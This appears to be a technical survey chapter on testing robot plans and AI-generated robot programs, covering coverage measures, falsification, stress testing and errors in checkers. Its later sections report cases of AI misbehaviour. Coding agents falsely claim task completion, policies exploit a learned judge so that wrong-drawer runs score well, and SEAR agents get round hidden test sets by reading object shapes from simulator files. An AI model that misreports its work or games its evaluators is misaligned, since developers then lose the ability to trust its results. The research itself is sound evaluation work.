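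Sixteen trials are enough to reject this endoscope controller, because the 95% interval for its success rate is 0% to 19.4%. They would be far too few to show that a controller is safe. A small sample can establish that a test environment differs greatly from the world, but it takes many more trials to show that the difference is small.

Even a precise comparison between a simulator and a real robot would miss situations that neither set of tests includes. ReSkill used a fixed set of object arrangements on the real robot and counted a trial as a failure if somebody had to intervene. A simulator could match the robot's success rate in such trials exactly and still not show what happens when someone moves a cup halfway through a task.

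### Coverage of the code

Software testers often judge whether their tests are thorough by measuring coverage, that is, which parts of a program or which inputs the tests have exercised. Two runs are enough to reach 100% on four common coverage measures for the last three lines of the faulty right-turn plan.

| Measure | What the tests must include | Runs needed here |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | every statement at least once | one, with a pedestrian |
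| Branch coverage | both outcomes of every condition | two |
| Path coverage | every route through the code | two |
| Combination coverage | every combination of input values | two, for the one yes/no observation |

In the first run, a pedestrian is in view when the plan checks for one. `stop` holds the robot until the pedestrian has gone, and then the robot turns. In the second run, nobody is in view and the robot turns at once. Both runs satisfy the pedestrian rule. The counterexample Yang and colleagues found follows the same path through the code as the first run, and `pedestrian_observed` returns the same value. The only difference is that a second pedestrian steps out during the stop, when the plan makes no observation.

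Path coverage is harder in plans with loops. `bring_backpack_1` can repeat its loop any number of times, so it has infinitely many paths and a tester has to set a limit. Even without loops, random runs can easily miss a path. Robo-Instruct uses 100 runs per program to cover its branches with high probability. If yes/no observations are independent and have even odds, 100 runs have a 4% chance of missing a path that requires five particular answers and a 91% chance of missing one that requires ten.

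Combination coverage can find faults that path coverage misses. The earlier plan steers right if there is an obstacle on the left, and otherwise steers left if there is one on the right. Three runs cover every path, one with an obstacle only on the left, one with an obstacle only on the right and one with no obstacle on either side. The dangerous case, with obstacles on both sides, follows the same path as an obstacle on the left alone. Combination coverage includes this case because it requires a test for every combination of the two observations.

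Testing every combination takes far longer as inputs are added, so testers often settle for covering every pair of values. Ten yes/no inputs have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen tests contain all four combinations of every pair. These tests would find any fault that depends on just two of the inputs at the start of a run, but they could miss one that depends on an input changing partway through.

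The tester can include such changes by recording what is true in the world during each call. For the faulty right-turn plan, using the value at the end of each call gives six cases.

| Call | Pedestrian in view | Nobody in view |
|---|---|---|
| `pedestrian_observed()` | first run | second run |
| `stop()` | not covered | first run |
| `velocity_publisher(...)` | not covered | both runs |

A run that covers the missing case for `stop()` will break the rule, because the plan always publishes a velocity next. The missing case for `velocity_publisher(...)` does not break the rule by itself, because the rule allows a pedestrian to step out just as the robot starts moving.

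The same table for `bring_backpack_1` would have a row for `ask` and a column for "person but no backpack". In RoboEval, that cell would stay empty however many runs the tester added. A cell can be empty because the runs have not reached that situation yet, because the simulator cannot produce it, or because the plan prevents it. The tester can find out which by trying to create the situation directly. If the simulator has no command to remove the backpack during a run, it cannot produce this situation. The table includes only the propositions the tester has thought of, and even ten of them give 1,024 cells for each call.

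### Adding tests to programs that had passed

In 2023, Jiawei Liu and colleagues examined how many wrong programs a standard benchmark for generated code accepted. The benchmark, HumanEval, asks a model to write short Python functions and checks each with a small number of tests. Their tool, EvalPlus, had a language model write more inputs, varied those automatically, and compared the functions' outputs with those of a correct solution. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, they report that using about 80 times as many tests reduced the models' measured pass rates by up to 28.9% and changed the ranking of some models, because many functions that had passed the original tests were wrong.

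For robot programs, extra starting situations serve a similar purpose. Robo-Instruct's repeated runs catch a program that looks for an apple and then tries to pick one up even if it found none. The program works whenever the simulator puts an apple in the room, so a single run misses the fault half the time. These checks found errors in about 51% of programs written by Llama 3, an open model from 2024.

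ReSkill is a more recent example, which uses Claude Opus 5.5 as the coding agent. The agent develops each simulated program on eight similar layouts, and further layouts help decide whether to keep a change. Sun and colleagues found that new versions repeatedly did better on the eight layouts but not on the others, where some did worse. For tasks where this happened, they now accept a new version only if it does better on a separate set of layouts whose execution records the agent cannot see.

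In the general pickup task, the initial program succeeded on all eight layouts used in development, but eight successes are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 31%. The version that the researchers eventually kept failed in 6 of its 57 episodes on other layouts.

Extra tests are easier to write for a HumanEval function than for a robot plan. The function's result depends on its arguments, so a tester can supply any value it accepts. A robot plan gets new inputs throughout the run, and the tester can supply only those that the simulator or laboratory can produce. Adding more layouts to ReSkill will vary where the cup starts, but it will not create a test in which someone removes the cup during the run.

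## Searching for failing runs

The test runs described so far are chosen independently. A directed search instead uses the results of earlier runs to choose later ones, and can reach a rare violation much sooner. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) distinguish three tasks: finding any failure (falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating how probable a failure is. All three need a simulator but not the plan's code.

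### Measuring how close a run came to a violation

A search has to know which of two clean runs came closer to breaking the rule. Signal temporal logic, which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, makes this possible for quantities such as distance and speed. It has the same operators as the logic used so far, with time limits added, and gives every formula a number on every trace, called its robustness. A positive number means that the trace satisfies the formula, a negative one means that it violates it, and the size is the margin. The number follows from a few rules:

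- A comparison such as distance ≥ 2 has robustness distance − 2.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest value over time, and "eventually" takes the largest.

Suppose a robot may move only while the nearest pedestrian is at least 2 metres away, written as G(moving → distance ≥ 2). A stationary robot satisfies the rule at any distance, so only steps where it moves can lower the robustness.

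| Step | Robot | Nearest pedestrian | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | standing | 1.0 m | no limit |
| 1 | moving | 4.0 m | +2.0 m |
| 2 | moving | 2.6 m | +0.6 m |
| 3 | moving | 3.1 m | +1.1 m |

The smallest margin is +0.6 metres, so that is the robustness of the run.

Suppose a search varies when the second pedestrian sets off in runs of the faulty right-turn plan. In the first run, the pedestrian gets no closer than 5.0 metres while the robot is moving, and the robustness is +3.0. Setting off two seconds earlier brings the pedestrian within 3.2 metres and lowers the robustness to +1.2. Setting off another two seconds earlier reduces the distance to 1.4 metres and the robustness to −0.6, which is a violation. A pass-or-fail result would not have distinguished the first two runs.

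The original pedestrian rule, G(pedestrian → X ¬velocity), does not help the search in this way, because its propositions are only true or false and every run that satisfies the rule gets the same value. The tester first has to replace a proposition with a suitable number. If a requirement combines quantities in different units, such as metres and kilometres per hour, one can hide changes in the other merely because its numbers are larger or smaller.

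### Falsification on a simulated car

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) works through an example from ARCH-COMP, a competition for falsification tools. A simulated car must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. The robustness is 120 minus the peak speed, so a peak of 119.6 gives +0.4 and a peak of 120.2 gives −0.2. Falsification minimises the robustness by choosing ten numbers, the throttle position at seven moments and the brake pressure at three. The simulator fills in the values between them.

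Random sampling found no violation in ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each. FReaK, a tool that learns a simplified model of the car and uses it to calculate which input looks worst, averaged 4.8 simulations. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5-mini, propose the inputs. It received the formula and the names of the signals, and its first proposal violated the requirement in all ten attempts. In a trace from another model, the reasoning was to use full throttle and no brake. The names made a large difference. With unnamed inputs and only the robustness as feedback, the smaller GPT-5-nano failed in one of ten attempts and averaged 25.2 simulations in the others. With the names and the formula, it averaged 1.4.

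The 15,000 random simulations without a failure would give an upper bound of 0.02% on the failure rate. That bound is correct for pedal positions drawn at random, but a driver who keeps the accelerator fully pressed will break the limit every time.

Directed search can miss violations that other methods find, and misleading guidance can make it do worse than random sampling. The language model had the best result, or tied for it, on 14 of 21 requirements, but on four others it found no violations in ten attempts of 100 simulations each. FReaK found violations of all four in every attempt. Two of the four concern the car's gear, which takes only whole values, so the robustness stays constant while the inputs change, much as it does with true-or-false propositions. On a neural-network controller, the language model succeeded in one attempt out of ten, while random sampling succeeded in all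 ten after an average of 38.6 simulations.

### Looking for likely failures

The run with the lowest robustness may be unrealistic, such as one where a pedestrian runs at 40 kilometres an hour. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead. An early application was to ACAS X, which warns pilots of impending collisions. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that the method found several categories of near mid-air collision in a prototype, and that the results contributed to the system's certification.

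Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. At each time step, the search chooses how each pedestrian accelerates and how large the errors in the car's sensors are. A probability model, in which pedestrians on average keep walking at the same velocity, determines how unusual each choice is. Unusual choices add a penalty, and a run that ends without a collision adds a far larger one, which grows with the final distance between car and pedestrian. This distance therefore guides the search much as robustness does. The search uses reinforcement learning to find choices that lead to a collision with the smallest total penalty.

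The search found collisions because the driving model ignores anyone who is not yet in the road, so it reacts too late to someone moving quickly from the kerb. Koren and colleagues knew that their driving model was unsafe and used it to demonstrate the method. The ACAS X results are better evidence that the method can find problems in a system its developers intend to use.

Which failure counts as most likely also depends on the probability model. Koren and colleagues note that real pedestrians' behavior may depend on where the car is and how attentive the pedestrians are. If people often start running when they see a car coming, a collision that is unlikely under the model could be common on the street.

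### Sampling near the boundary of failure

Some searches aim to map where success turns into failure. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) does this for a hand-written pick-and-place program in simulation. Eight settings vary from run to run: friction, the object's mass, size, shape and off-centre weight, errors in the robot's joints, the number of obstacles, and the placement.

The first stage spreads 20,000 runs evenly over the settings, half on a Franka Panda arm and half on a UR5e, which uses fewer settings. ROBOGATE then divides the range of each continuous setting into ten bins and keeps the bins in which the Franka succeeded in 30% to 70% of runs. The second stage adds 10,000 Franka runs within the remaining ranges. All 30,000 runs took less than 14 hours on one workstation.

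Kim fits a formula to the Franka runs that predicts the risk of failure. Under this formula, the estimated friction the robot needs to succeed half of the time is 0.43 for a 0.1 kg object and 0.82 for a 1 kg object. The paper's text gives 0.62 for the heavier object, which doesn't match its formula.

The evidence that the second stage was well targeted is weak. For a randomly chosen pair of one failed and one successful run, the formula gives the failed run a higher risk 75.4% of the time when fitted to the first stage, and 78.0% when fitted to both. But the two stages together contain twice as many Franka runs as the first alone, so the improvement may come partly from more data. Kim also reports the same 75.4% for 20,000 evenly spread runs as for the first 10,000, but the paper lists no separate experiment of that size. The second stage covered 31.1% of the boundary zone, compared with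 about 40% expected from even sampling within the same ranges.

The Franka also failed often, in 66.7% of its first-stage runs and 36.1% of its second-stage runs. This method could miss a corner case because it examines one setting at a time. Suppose a fault appears only when friction, mass and size are all in the upper halves of their ranges, and each is equally likely to be in either half. The robot then fails in 12.5% of runs overall. For each setting, it succeeds in 75% of runs in the upper bins and 100% in the lower ones. No bin has a success rate between 30% and 70%, so ROBOGATE uses ranges that its designer chose in advance.

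### Importance sampling on the pedestrian plan

Directed search makes violations more frequent, so the share of failing runs no longer equals the violation rate in normal use. Importance sampling corrects for this if the tester knows how the probabilities have changed.

On the quiet street, a pedestrian is in view in 10% of runs of the faulty right-turn plan, and a second pedestrian appears in 2% of those. If the tester raises both probabilities to 50% in the simulator, the plan breaks the pedestrian rule in a quarter of runs. The tester then weights each run by the probability of its situation on the street divided by its probability in the simulator.

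| Situation | On the street | In the simulator | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| no pedestrian at first | 90% | 50% | 1.8 |
| one pedestrian | 9.8% | 25% | 0.392 |
| a second pedestrian as well | 0.2% | 25% | 0.008 |

To estimate the violation rate, the tester adds up the weights of the violating runs and divides by the total number of runs. About 25 of 100 runs should be violations, which gives 25 × 0.008 / 100 = 0.002, the true rate of 0.2%. The estimate will usually fall between 0.13% and 0.27%. With the original probabilities, the tester would need about 16,600 runs for the same precision.

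The tester can also use the same 100 runs to predict the violation rate on another street. On the busy street described earlier, the two probabilities are 60% and 18%, so a violating run has a weight of (0.6/0.5) × (0.18/0.5) = 0.432. A quarter of 0.432 is 0.108, which agrees with the earlier figure of about 11%. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no general way to make such a conversion. The conversion works here because the streets differ only in two known probabilities. If the tester has those probabilities wrong, the estimate will be wrong however many runs there are.

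Making one kind of failure more frequent leaves fewer runs for finding others. Suppose the robot also clips the kerb in 1% of runs that start with nobody in view. The chance of seeing this at least once in 100 runs is 60% with the street's own probabilities and 39% with the changed ones. Importance sampling is therefore most useful when the tester already knows, from the code or an earlier search, which events lead to the failure.

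### SENTINEL and its "all paths" formulas

*SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests language models that control simulated household robots. It samples runs repeatedly and does not steer them towards failure. It checks only the sampled runs, although its formulas are about "all paths", which could suggest that it checks every possible run.

Experts write general safety rules in temporal logic, such as "a fire source that is on must not be next to something flammable". For each scene, the system fills in the actual objects, such as a candle and a towel. It then tests a model at three levels. At the semantic level, the model has to translate safety rules from English into logic. GPT-5.5 produced an equivalent formula for 71.4% of the rules, and Claude Opus 4.7 for 76.4%.

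At the plan level, Zhan and colleagues sample five lists of subgoals from the model for each of 91 long household tasks, and a checker compares each list with the rules. At the trajectory level, they run the model's actions in AI2-THOR, a simulator with physical interactions, five times for each of 120 short and 91 long tasks.

| Level | Model | Reached the goal | Safe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
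| Plan | GPT-5.5 | 90.2% | 89.9% | 86.9% |
| Plan | Claude Opus 4.7 | 88.2% | 91.9% | 87.7% |
| Trajectory | GPT-5.5 | 67.8% | 67.3% | 51.7% |
| Trajectory | Claude Opus 4.7 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 41.2% |

The levels use different simulators and tasks, so the table does not show exactly how much safety is lost in execution. But in some cases, a plan that looks safe goes wrong when the robot carries it out. In one, the robot picks up a wine bottle and then opens an overhead cabinet. No rule forbids that order, but the robot causes a collision because it is still holding the bottle when it opens the cabinet.

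To check the trajectories, SENTINEL merges the five executions of a task into a tree. All five start from the same state, and any two share a branch until they first differ. The checker then evaluates formulas in computation tree logic, which adds "for all paths" (A) and "there is a path" (E) to the operators about time. SENTINEL's safety checks use A. For example, AG ¬collision means that no path in the tree contains a collision. If a path violates a formula, the checker returns that path as a counterexample. Otherwise, it reports that the task is safe.

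The tree satisfies AG ¬collision exactly when each of the five traces satisfies G ¬collision. Merging the traces saves time because the checker examines shared beginnings only once. Checking 100 traces took 0.82 seconds instead of 18. But merging adds no new behaviour, so a check of "all paths" covers only the sampled ones. If the robot takes a dangerous branch 10% of the time, the probability that five independent samples all miss it is 0.9^5, or 59%. The tester would need 29 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it.

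The branches also come mainly from the language model, which can give different actions for the same prompt and starting state. A tree may therefore combine several plans, so the results describe the generator more than any one plan.

Zhan and colleagues write that their sampling method "does not yield a formal safety guarantee" and can miss violations. They chose sampling because realistic scenes have too many states to examine exhaustively and nobody has a usable probability model of a language model's output. They do not claim a statistical guarantee either, since that would require independent samples from a fixed process, and an agent's behaviour changes with its prompt, settings and model version.

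Five samples are enough to find common problems. In 20 tasks that involved carrying a lit candle, none of the 100 executions by an agent using GPT-5 was both successful and safe, because the robot's movement software took the candle past towels and other flammable objects. Counterexamples also help with repairs. When Claude Opus 4.7 received up to three rounds of them, the share of safe executions rose by 10.8 percentage points, compared with 5.2 points when the feedback came from a language model acting as judge. That judge overlooked or misidentified the problem in nearly 83% of the unsafe executions.

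### What a failed search proves

If a directed search ends without finding a violation, the zero-failure bound does not apply, because the runs are not a random sample. The search may have found nothing only because its method suited the problem poorly. On the four ARCH-COMP requirements for which the language model found no violation, FReaK needed between 2 and 46 simulations on average to find one.

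The tester can draw a stronger conclusion if they know a limit on how fast robustness can change. Suppose it changes by at most L, called a Lipschitz constant, for each unit of change in the situation. If every possible situation lies within a distance r of a tested one, and every tested situation has robustness above L × r, then no situation violates the requirement.

For example, a tester varies a pedestrian's starting position along a 10-metre stretch of pavement and knows that moving the pedestrian by one metre changes the robustness by at most one metre. Testing every half metre takes 21 runs and leaves no position more than 0.25 metres from a tested one. If the robustness is above 0.25 metres in all 21 runs, the robot keeps its distance for every starting position on the stretch, including untested ones.

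*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) lists such limits on the rate of change as one of three main ways to obtain guarantees from data. But this approach needs many runs. With ten points per dimension, a grid over six dimensions needs a million runs, which take about 12 days at one second each or almost two years at one minute each. The eight settings in ROBOGATE would need 100 million. Its 10,000 evenly spread Franka runs match a grid with only about three points per dimension (the ROBOGATE paper gives 5.6, but the eighth root of 10,000 is 3.2).

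*ModelGuard* (2021), a tool for checking models against observed data, abandoned a uniform grid for this reason. Choosing the points more carefully helps, but only to a limited extent. In a robot-arm experiment in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026), sampling aimed at extreme cases made better use of each run, but the task still became much harder as the number of dimensions grew.

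The tester also has to know the limit L. *Formal Verification of Safety Critical Autonomous Systems via Bayesian Optimization* (2020) proves that a robustness measure with such a limit always exists for the class of requirements it covers. However, that limit is on how fast the robustness changes with the recorded signals. The signals themselves can jump after a tiny change in the situation if the plan has a branch. Consider a moving robot whose plan checks the distance to a pedestrian once:

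```python
if distance_ahead() >= 2.0:
    velocity_publisher()
elif distance_ahead() < 1.9:
    stop()
```

Between 1.9 and 2.0 metres, neither condition is true, so the robot keeps its last speed and drives on towards the pedestrian. Tests at 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 metres can all pass with a good margin. No finite L holds across the edges of the gap, and a value estimated from the three tests would be misleadingly small. Someone who reads the code can add a test on each side of every comparison's threshold and use a grid within each branch, where the robot's behaviour may well be smooth.

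*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) examines a similar problem in programs that predict a cart's motion. If two smooth predictions differ strongly at one point, they must also differ in a region around it, and the less sharply the predictions can change, the larger that region must be. This does not hold at a wall that stops the cart abruptly, because the motion has no finite rate of change there. A program that omits the wall can therefore agree with every sampled run in which the cart never reaches it. In the experiments, a planner that relied on such a program drove the cart against the wall in every episode.

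Every search in this section covers only the quantities that the tester chose to vary, even when a grid provides a guarantee. Koren and colleagues varied pedestrian motion and sensor errors on a road with no other traffic, so their search could not find a case in which the car brakes for a pedestrian and another car hits it from behind. In the ARCH-COMP example, the throttle settings are more than eight seconds apart, so the search cannot try a quick tap on the pedal.

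Sometimes the variable a search leaves out is the simulator. Kim fine-tuned GR00T N1.6, a neural network that controls a robot directly, and it succeeded in 97.65% of trials in one simulator. In another simulator, with different physics, graphics and objects, it failed in all 68 scenarios, while the hand-written program succeeded in all of them. A search confined to the first simulator could not have covered these differences.

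## Errors in recording and judging a run

An error in recording a run, or in deciding from the recording whether the run was acceptable, can make a violating run count as a clean one. The methods so far don't account for these errors, because they assume that a test exposes a violation whenever it executes a violating run.

### What a trace leaves out

Li and colleagues return to the program that puts a coffee pot on a stove. A clean log is the same whether the pot is flat on the burner or tilted. The log of `bring_backpack_2` is also the same whether the person who answered "Yes" loaded the backpack or did nothing.

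A log of function calls can even hide the second pedestrian. In the earlier examples, a simulator supplied the value of *pedestrian* at every step. A call log contains that value only for steps where the plan calls `pedestrian_observed`. The counterexample for the faulty right-turn plan then looks like this:

| Step | Call | In front of the robot | Simulator's record | Call log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
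| 0 | `pedestrian_observed()` returns True | first pedestrian | pedestrian | pedestrian |
| 1 | `stop()` | second pedestrian steps out | pedestrian, stop | stop |
| 2 | `velocity_publisher(...)` | second pedestrian is crossing | pedestrian, velocity | velocity |

The simulator's record violates G(pedestrian → X ¬velocity), but the call log satisfies it. This plan passes any test that uses the call log, because whenever its one observation returns True, the next call is `stop()`.

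Vision errors cause the same problem. If the detector mistakes a cushion for the backpack, a robot running `bring_backpack_2` asks someone to load a backpack that is not there, and the log records *backpack* as true. The robot asks only after the detector has reported both a person and a backpack, so a log based on the same detector will satisfy the backpack rule however inaccurate the detector is. To notice the mistake, the tester needs another source of information, such as the simulator's state, a second camera or a person in the room.

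Some checkers also treat a command as a result. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, found this in RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots. Its checkers read how far the program has told the gripper to open, not where the fingers are. In one test, the robot was holding a computer mouse 21 cm above its target stand when the program told the gripper to open. The checker reported success on the next physics step, while the mouse was still in the gripper.

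*Veritas* (2026), which has a coding agent write checkers for software tasks, deals with missing evidence by first giving the agent a list of the evidence the checker will have. If nothing on the list could show whether a requirement was met, the agent must declare that requirement unchecked instead of inventing a substitute. For the delivery robot, "the backpack is in the basket" would stay unchecked until somebody added a weight sensor or a photograph of the basket.

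### Reaching the goal unsafely

Many checkers test only whether the robot reached its goal. A robot sent to fetch a backpack would pass even if it knocked over a lamp before bringing it back.

In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how often runs judged successful were unsafe. They tested end-to-end policies rather than plans, but on benchmarks whose success checks are also used to judge generated programs. They left the tasks and success checks unchanged and added safety rules in signal temporal logic. For example, contact forces must stay below 200 newtons, objects that are not part of the task must not move more than 5 mm, and the robot must not tilt what it carries by more than 15 degrees.

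On LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, 15 of the 18 policies succeeded in more than 90% of runs but still broke at least one safety rule in 18–28% of runs. The safest of these reached the goal in 97.6% of runs and broke a rule in 18%. On the kitchen tasks of RoboCasa-365, between 38% and 56% of each policy's successful runs were unsafe. More successful policies were not necessarily safer. Among five policies that started from the same situations, success ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, while the share of safe runs stayed between 48.9% and 52.0%.

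These percentages depend on what Fan and colleagues counted as unsafe, and nudging a salt shaker by 6 mm usually does no harm. In one task, taking an object out of a drawer, every successful run of every policy broke a rule, so the task may be impossible without contact that the rules forbid. But 4 of 26 successful runs were also unsafe in a small pilot that used a real robot arm and checked two kinds of rule.

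A trace can also miss short events if it records the robot's state too infrequently. In the LIBERO runs that exceeded a force limit, the longest period above the limit was typically a single control step. A trace that kept only every tenth step would miss about nine out of ten such events. An object pushed out of place normally stayed there for more than 40 steps, so the same trace would record it.

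Once a checker can tell safe successes from unsafe ones, developers can train a policy to prefer the safe ones. Fan and colleagues did this with 607 pairs of successful runs, each with one safe and one unsafe run from the same starting situation. Averaged over three training runs, the share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%.

### How often checkers are wrong

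A checker can pass a bad run or fail a good one. False passes weaken the upper bound that clean runs place on the violation rate. Suppose a plan violates its specification with probability p, and the checker catches each violation with probability d, independently of the others. The tester then sees violations at a rate of only p × d, so the upper bound must be divided by d. If the checker catches half of all violations, 299 clean runs bound the violation rate at 2% instead of 1%. If the checker never catches a certain kind of violation, clean runs can't bound how often it occurs, however many there are.

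**Code that reads the simulator's state** has access to exact positions and forces, but a person or a model still has to write it correctly. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Faster and Better?*, audited seven manipulation benchmarks and found 22 bugs, including errors in the success checks, wrong instructions, impossible starting situations and results that nobody could reproduce. In one task, the instruction told the robot to turn on the stove, but the checker required the stove to be off. On one group of tasks, fixing the bugs raised a policy's success rate from 0.4% to 53.2%.

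Chen and colleagues classed overly permissive checkers separately, as one of four design limitations. In one task, the robot had to pick up a bottle and drop it in a bin. A policy modified to run faster instead knocked the bottle off the table, and the bottle rolled into the region that counted as the bin. When the checker also required the gripper to be above the bin shortly before the bottle fell, the fast policy's success rate dropped from 28% to 22%. The original policy stayed at 24%, so the correction reversed their ranking.

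Chen and colleagues started from results that looked suspicious, so their count is not an error rate. Song and colleagues searched more systematically, covering 142 tasks in three benchmarks. A language model compared each task's instruction with its checker's code, looked for situations where the two might conflict, and built them in the simulator. A second model, which did not see the code, judged the resulting pictures. This process found 61 defects in 49 tasks. Of these defects, 40 let the robot pass without completing the task, and 21 made it fail after completing the task.

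When the same runs were rescored with repaired checkers, nine policies on RoboTwin 2.0 and RoboCasa365 lost between 3.3% and 12.5% of their credited successes, and two others lost none. One policy lost every success on a bell-ringing task because its gripper had stopped above the bell without touching it. On the third benchmark, RoboDojo, most of the defects had caused valid runs to be marked as failures, and success rates went up after the repairs. Such errors can survive because developers often validate a checker on expert demonstrations, which complete the task in the intended way.

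**Checks by the model that wrote the plan** can repeat the plan's mistakes. If the model identifies "the left burner" from the wrong side of the stove, it may write a program that puts the pot on the wrong burner and a check that accepts that position. *RUIBench* (2026) measured a simpler kind of self-check, in which a coding agent controls a robot and says when the task is complete. Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed episodes, and Codex in 70.9%. In a later analysis of 23 tasks, a fresh judge given only the final images the agent had already received recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. The agent therefore usually had evidence of the failure but did not recognise it.

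*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), a study of ten agents on software tasks, found that when the agents checked their own work, about 93% of the errors they reported were real, but they missed many others. If the same holds for robots, a failed self-check is good evidence of a fault, but a passed one is much weaker evidence that there is none.

**Vision-language models** judge a run from images or video. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 of them on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes a model accepts and the share of failures it rejects. Guessing scores 0.5, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. On assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a small part is fully seated, no model scored above 0.60. The strongest current models were not tested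 and may do better.

A judge with this accuracy will rarely pass every run of even a perfect plan unless it is biased towards passing runs. If it were right 77% of the time on both successes and failures, its chance of accepting 20 good runs in a row would be 0.77^20, or about 0.5%. An informal look at one model's reasoning on FailBench suggests that it does have this bias and treats unclear images as successes. Li and colleagues found the same bias in other studies. An evaluator in a system called Thea was right at 84 of 90 checkpoints, and all six errors were false passes. In a more extreme case, the language-model judge in SENTINEL overlooked or misidentified the problem in about 83% of unsafe executions.

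**Temporal formulas** remove errors of judgement, because a correct program for evaluating them computes the exact answer for the trace it receives. But the answer covers only what the trace records and the formula requires. With the call log above, the pedestrian formula is true on the trace even though the robot drives at a pedestrian. Errors can also be missed when a rule is switched off. SafeVLA-Bench switches off the tilt rule for the whole run in a task that involves tilting a bottle into a wine rack, so the checker would miss a dangerous tilt on the way to the rack.

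*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to judge robot policies, describes a trade-off between how easy a judgement is to get and how far a tester can trust it. People are a fairly direct source of judgements, but it costs too much to have them review every run. Learned judges are cheap, but their accuracy depends on how well they generalise beyond their training data.

### Repairing plans until the checker accepts them

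A checker's errors matter more when its verdicts determine which plans are kept. *Task Success is not Enough* (2024) describes an early repair loop in which a language model writes a robot program, a vision-language model reviews a video of the run, and the first model revises the program until the reviewer finds nothing undesirable. The loop can end because the program is good or because the reviewer missed a fault.

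Suppose that out of 100 plans, ten have a fault that the checker always catches, ten have one that it never catches, and the rest are correct. An agent repairs every plan that the checker rejects, which reduces the number of faulty plans from 20 to 10. The checker caught half of the original faulty plans, but it catches none of those that remain. Selection with a perfect checker, discussed earlier, left mainly faults that rarely cause a violation, whereas a fault that survives this checker may cause one in every run.

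*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that practise on simulated robot tasks and save what they learn. One agent had to build its own success detector, and it used 16 episodes to calibrate a check for object placement. The check later reported success in 699 runs, and 91% of those reports were wrong. Each wrong report ended the attempt, and the agent saved it in memory as a fact. The agent's final score was 4.6%, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two others with the same setup. Those two scores also differ considerably, so the detector may not explain the whole gap. Even if the check had been right on all 16 calibration episodes, its error rate on similar episodes could still have been as high as 17%, and the later runs may not have been similar.

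Failures can become harder to detect even if the checker has no influence on training. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated robot that places a cube in a tray. They repeatedly adjusted a scripted controller's settings to resemble those of its successful runs, using the simulator's exact state to decide which runs had succeeded. A vision-language model also judged the runs, but its verdicts did not affect the controller. They focused on "hovers", failures in which the robot ends the run still holding the cube above the tray floor.

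| | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Runs ending in a hover | 15.9% | 1.8% |
| Share of hovers the judge accepted | 31.1% | 50.0% |
| Runs ending in an accepted hover | 5.0% | 0.9% |

The judge's camera was low and in front of the tray, so the rim could hide the gap under a cube that was nearly in place. In a separate test, the judge wrongly accepted 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of 160 above it. Training the controller removed most hovers of both kinds, but the share of hovers that were below the rim rose from 31.3% to 52.6%. A tester who measured the judge on the untrained controller would multiply the bound on hovers by about 1.45 to allow for missed ones, but the correct factor for the trained controller is 2.

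Part of this effect comes from how the controller was adjusted. When Guan and colleagues refitted the settings to all runs, including failures, the share of hovers the judge accepted still rose to 41.4%. The result covers only one judge, one task and one camera position, but it shows that a judge's error rate measured on an early version of a controller may not apply to a later one.

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a case where the judge does control the training. They trained a neural policy to open the middle of several drawers, using scores from Robometer, a model that rates robot runs from images. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of runs that failed because the robot opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. With the simulator's own measure of task completion in place of Robometer, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by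 only 1.6, which could be chance. The policies behaved similarly on a real robot, which opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training with the simulator's measure.

Robometer scored wrong-drawer runs almost as high as successes, with averages of 0.61 and 0.64, compared with 0.32 for all runs. The policy could therefore improve its score by turning low-scoring failures into either successes or wrong-drawer runs. Two routine checks would have missed this problem, because the success rate was rising and Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But most failures achieved very little, which made them easy to recognise. When the failure was a wrong-drawer run, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time.

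These experiments adjusted a controller's settings or trained a neural network. Li and colleagues note that nobody has yet systematically measured the same effect in searches over programs. The SEAR case shows that the effect can occur in such searches, but not how often.

### Hidden tests, independent checkers and tests of the checker

One remedy is to keep the final test away from the agent. In SEAR, agents can use some starting situations freely and receive scores on others during development. A separate judge then runs the frozen program on a third set, which the agent has never seen, and ignores any success the program claims. Wang and colleagues report that agents still found ways around this separation, for instance by reading the shapes of objects from the simulator's files.

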